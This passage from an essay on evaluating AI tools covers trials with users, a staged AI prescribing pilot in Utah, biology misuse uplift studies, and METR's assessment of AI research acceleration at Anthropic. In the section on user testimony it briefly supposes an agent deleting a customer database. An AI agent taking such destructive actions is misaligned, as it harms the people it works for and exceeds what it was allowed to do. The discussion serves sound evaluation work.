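A trial that lasts one afternoon measures how people use a model when it is new to them. They may later learn its weaknesses, stop checking its answers or start ignoring it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of computer advice, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 considered whether people's behaviour might change as they use the tool.

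They recommend that researchers estimate four separate effects. The invented figures below show third-month results for four groups of doctors in a trial.

| Group | Months 1 and 2 | Month 3 | Correct decisions in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never has AI | No AI | No AI | 70% |
| Starts in month 3 | No AI | AI | 80% |
| Always has AI | AI | AI | 76% |
| Stops in month 3 | AI | No AI | 65% |

- The immediate effect is what happens when doctors first get AI: 80 − 70 = +10 points.
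- The habituation effect is the difference between doctors who are used to AI and doctors who have just got it: 76 − 80 = −4 points.
- The global effect compares always having AI with never having it: 76 − 70 = +6 points. It is the sum of the first two.
- The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost AI with doctors who never had it: 65 − 70 = −5 points.

A trial that measured only the global effect would show a gain of 6 points. The hospital would not learn that the gain used to be larger, or that its doctors would now do worse than before if the system went down. A global effect of zero could also hide a tool that helps at first and then makes people careless, or one that gets in the way until people learn to use it, and these two problems call for different remedies. The trial of patent lawyers came close to measuring a skilling effect by having them review a flawed draft without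 AI after three months.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design they call a stepped double wedge. It has the same four kinds of group, and people start and stop using AI at different times. They also work out how many people to put in each group to minimize the largest likely error in the estimates.

They show that randomly choosing which decisions get AI, as METR did with tasks in its early-2025 trial, can give biased results if using AI changes how people work without it. Suppose each doctor in the example has AI for half of their patients, and this changes how the doctors work as much as having it for every patient would. They would be right 76% of the time with AI and 65% without it, so the trial would show a gain of 11 points. The hospital would gain only 6 points by introducing the tool, because its doctors were right 70% of the time before they had it.

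The new design splits people among many groups, which makes each estimate less precise. If a researcher only wants the global effect, giving half of the people AI throughout and the other half none is more efficient. The calculations also assume that the tool gives a single recommendation and stays the same during the trial. The authors acknowledge that most language models do neither, but think the same concepts apply. If a company updated its model halfway through, it couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the users or the update.

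### A staged rollout in Utah

An organisation can also introduce a tool in stages to limit the harm while it learns. In October 2026, a state-approved pilot in Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions after it makes them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

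The plan limits several parts of the formula. The short list limits severity, since a wrong cream usually does less damage than a wrong pill. The first stage limits the number of uses and gives a physician a chance to catch each error before it reaches a patient.

The first stage is better for protecting patients than for measuring the error rate. If the system chose wrongly for 2% of patients, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no errors among the first 100. A reviewer who noticed every error would expect to see ten among the first 500. Seeing none in 500 would suggest a true error rate below about 0.6%.

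This assumes the physicians notice the errors. A physician who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may look less carefully at the 81st. The pilot could test for this by having a second physician examine some patients without seeing what the system chose.

Suppose the system eventually writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, 2% of them wrong, and a physician checks a weekly sample of 50. The physician would see about one of the 20 errors. Over several months, these checks should be enough to notice if the system got worse, but they wouldn't protect the other 19 patients each week. The stages also depend on how many patients the system has treated, with no limit on errors, so what the reviewers do when they find errors matters a lot. To learn whether patients are better off, Utah would also have to compare them with similar people who saw a doctor.

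### When the user intends harm

If a user wants to hurt people, for example by making a weapon, the model does harm by giving correct help. Its errors then protect the public, unless the user is skilled enough to notice and correct them.

Average uplift is a poor measure of this risk because a single successful attack could do enormous damage. Suppose 1,000 people would attempt an attack, and 990 of them would fail with or without AI. The other ten are skilled, and AI raises each one's chance of success from 2% to 10%. The average chance across all 1,000 rises from 0.02% to 0.1%. No trial of ordinary size could detect that change, since a random sample of 150 of these people would probably include only one or two of the skilled ones. But the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 1.

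Researchers have tested whether language models could help novices misuse biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to attempt laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. About four people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with about five without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't show whether models helped the most capable participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Helping someone answer questions is evidently different from helping them do laboratory work. Both studies used models from 2025, so the laboratory trial offers little reassurance about current ones.

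An assessor of misuse should therefore recruit some people who already have relevant skills, give them plenty of time, and report both the average result and how many people reached a dangerous level. The best single result isn't enough, because the person who achieved it might have done equally well without AI. Comparing the best performers with AI to the best without it is more useful.

### What users' testimony can show

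People's opinion of a tool can improve even if their decisions don't. In the medical advice trial, people who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they chose no better next steps and named fewer relevant conditions. A regulator who relied on their reviews would have concluded that GPT-4o was helping them.

Users' testimony is better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does. If an engineer reports that an agent deleted a customer database, and the assessor confirms it in the logs, the assessor knows that such a failure is possible, even if a hundred other engineers say nothing similar has happened to them, and can look for its cause. Users can also explain why they stopped checking the output, which an assessor can't learn from a benchmark.

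Anthropic has surveyed its staff to help estimate how much faster its research has become. The estimate informs an important risk decision, because if AI greatly speeds up AI research, more dangerous models could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The surveys Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the company's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

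Even a precise answer can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. It considers that very unlikely. The staff may have been reporting speed rather than value.

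In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the pace of model improvement had roughly doubled. According to Lorica, METR reviewed employee surveys but gave them little weight. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

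The two figures measure different things. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait days for a model to finish training, and then find that the idea didn't work. METR's estimate relied more on internal data and benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that in METR's main analysis the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.4 times as fast when METR included other companies' models.

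METR also interviewed about 15 employees, who suggested possible reasons for the faster progress. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tries far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. These accounts can't settle how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR's estimate of about 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement.

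A deployment decision can require more precision than any survey offers. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. A poll whose answers could be several times too high cannot show whether the true figure is just above or just below two.

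Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which makes the assessment a kind of testimony too. It is better testimony than a staff poll because METR saw the data, explained how it could be wrong and took no payment from Anthropic. (One member of the team had received a job offer from the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.)

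To improve such surveys, METR suggests asking how much more valuable people's work has become rather than how much faster they are, and questioning managers or productivity researchers as well as the people doing the work. Researchers could also survey the same people every year and compare their predictions with what they later report. To find out how much people value AI, METR suggests asking what they would accept in return for losing it for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them.

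### The case against heavier testing

The strongest practical objection to trials with users is that the results arrive too late. Bean and colleagues collected their last answers in October 2024 and published almost 16 months later, in February 2026, when GPT-4o was old. Trials can also be expensive. METR expects trials that compare work with and without AI to become more expensive because working without AI takes more and more extra effort, and many developers already refuse to take part.

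Delay can also cause harm. One in six American adults was already asking chatbots for health information at least once a month, according to a survey that Bean and colleagues cite. If a regulator holds back a specialised medical tool for two years of testing, many people will go on using a general chatbot that nobody has tested for the purpose.

But most of those 16 months went on analysing, writing up and reviewing the trial. Collecting the answers took less than eight weeks, and paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each came to about £2,900. The doctors' and researchers' time would have cost far more. Still, a company that had the scenarios ready could run a similar trial before a release without waiting for a journal. A trial of a tool that takes months to learn can't be shortened in the same way.

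How much testing is worthwhile depends on how much the tool will be used. In the earlier example, novices caused £60,000 of harm in 10,000 uses. If the tool will only ever have 10,000 uses, a £100,000 trial would cost more than the harm it could prevent. At 10 million uses, the harm would be £60 million, and a trial that led to even a small improvement would pay for itself.

Cheaper methods can replace some of this testing, but each leaves something out.

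| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | How often the model is right on fixed questions | What users leave out of their requests or ignore in the answers |
| Simulated users | How the model handles a conversation | The range of mistakes that real people make |
| Running the model unseen beside real work | How often it is right on real cases | How people would respond to its advice |
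| Usage records | What people do with the model, on a very large scale | What would have happened without it, and often what happened afterwards |
| Counts of output, such as merged code | Whether people produce more | Whether the extra work is worth anything |
| Surveys | Users' reasons, worries and reported failures | The true size of any gain |

Bean and colleagues tested the first two methods against their own results. They gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams on the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer in the matching scenario.

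They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right next step 57% of the time, compared with less than 44% for real people. They also varied much less than real people, and were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how hard real people found it. Simulated users may still be a cheap way to find obvious faults, but in this trial they would have made the chatbots look safer than they were.

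An assessor can also save time by measuring the parts of the formula separately. The error rate changes with every model, but a company can measure it without recruiting anyone if it already has realistic requests with known answers. Measuring the share of errors that people miss requires participants, but not necessarily a long trial. If the model errs 2% of the time, a tester would have to watch about 2,500 uses to see 50 errors. Planting 50 known errors among correct answers would require far fewer uses, and the company could repeat the test with each new model.

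Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model really makes, and people who suspect a test will look harder. Reusing errors the model has made before would help with the first problem. The second is harder to avoid, although a company could slip occasional planted errors into ordinary work, as long as someone removes them before they reach a customer.
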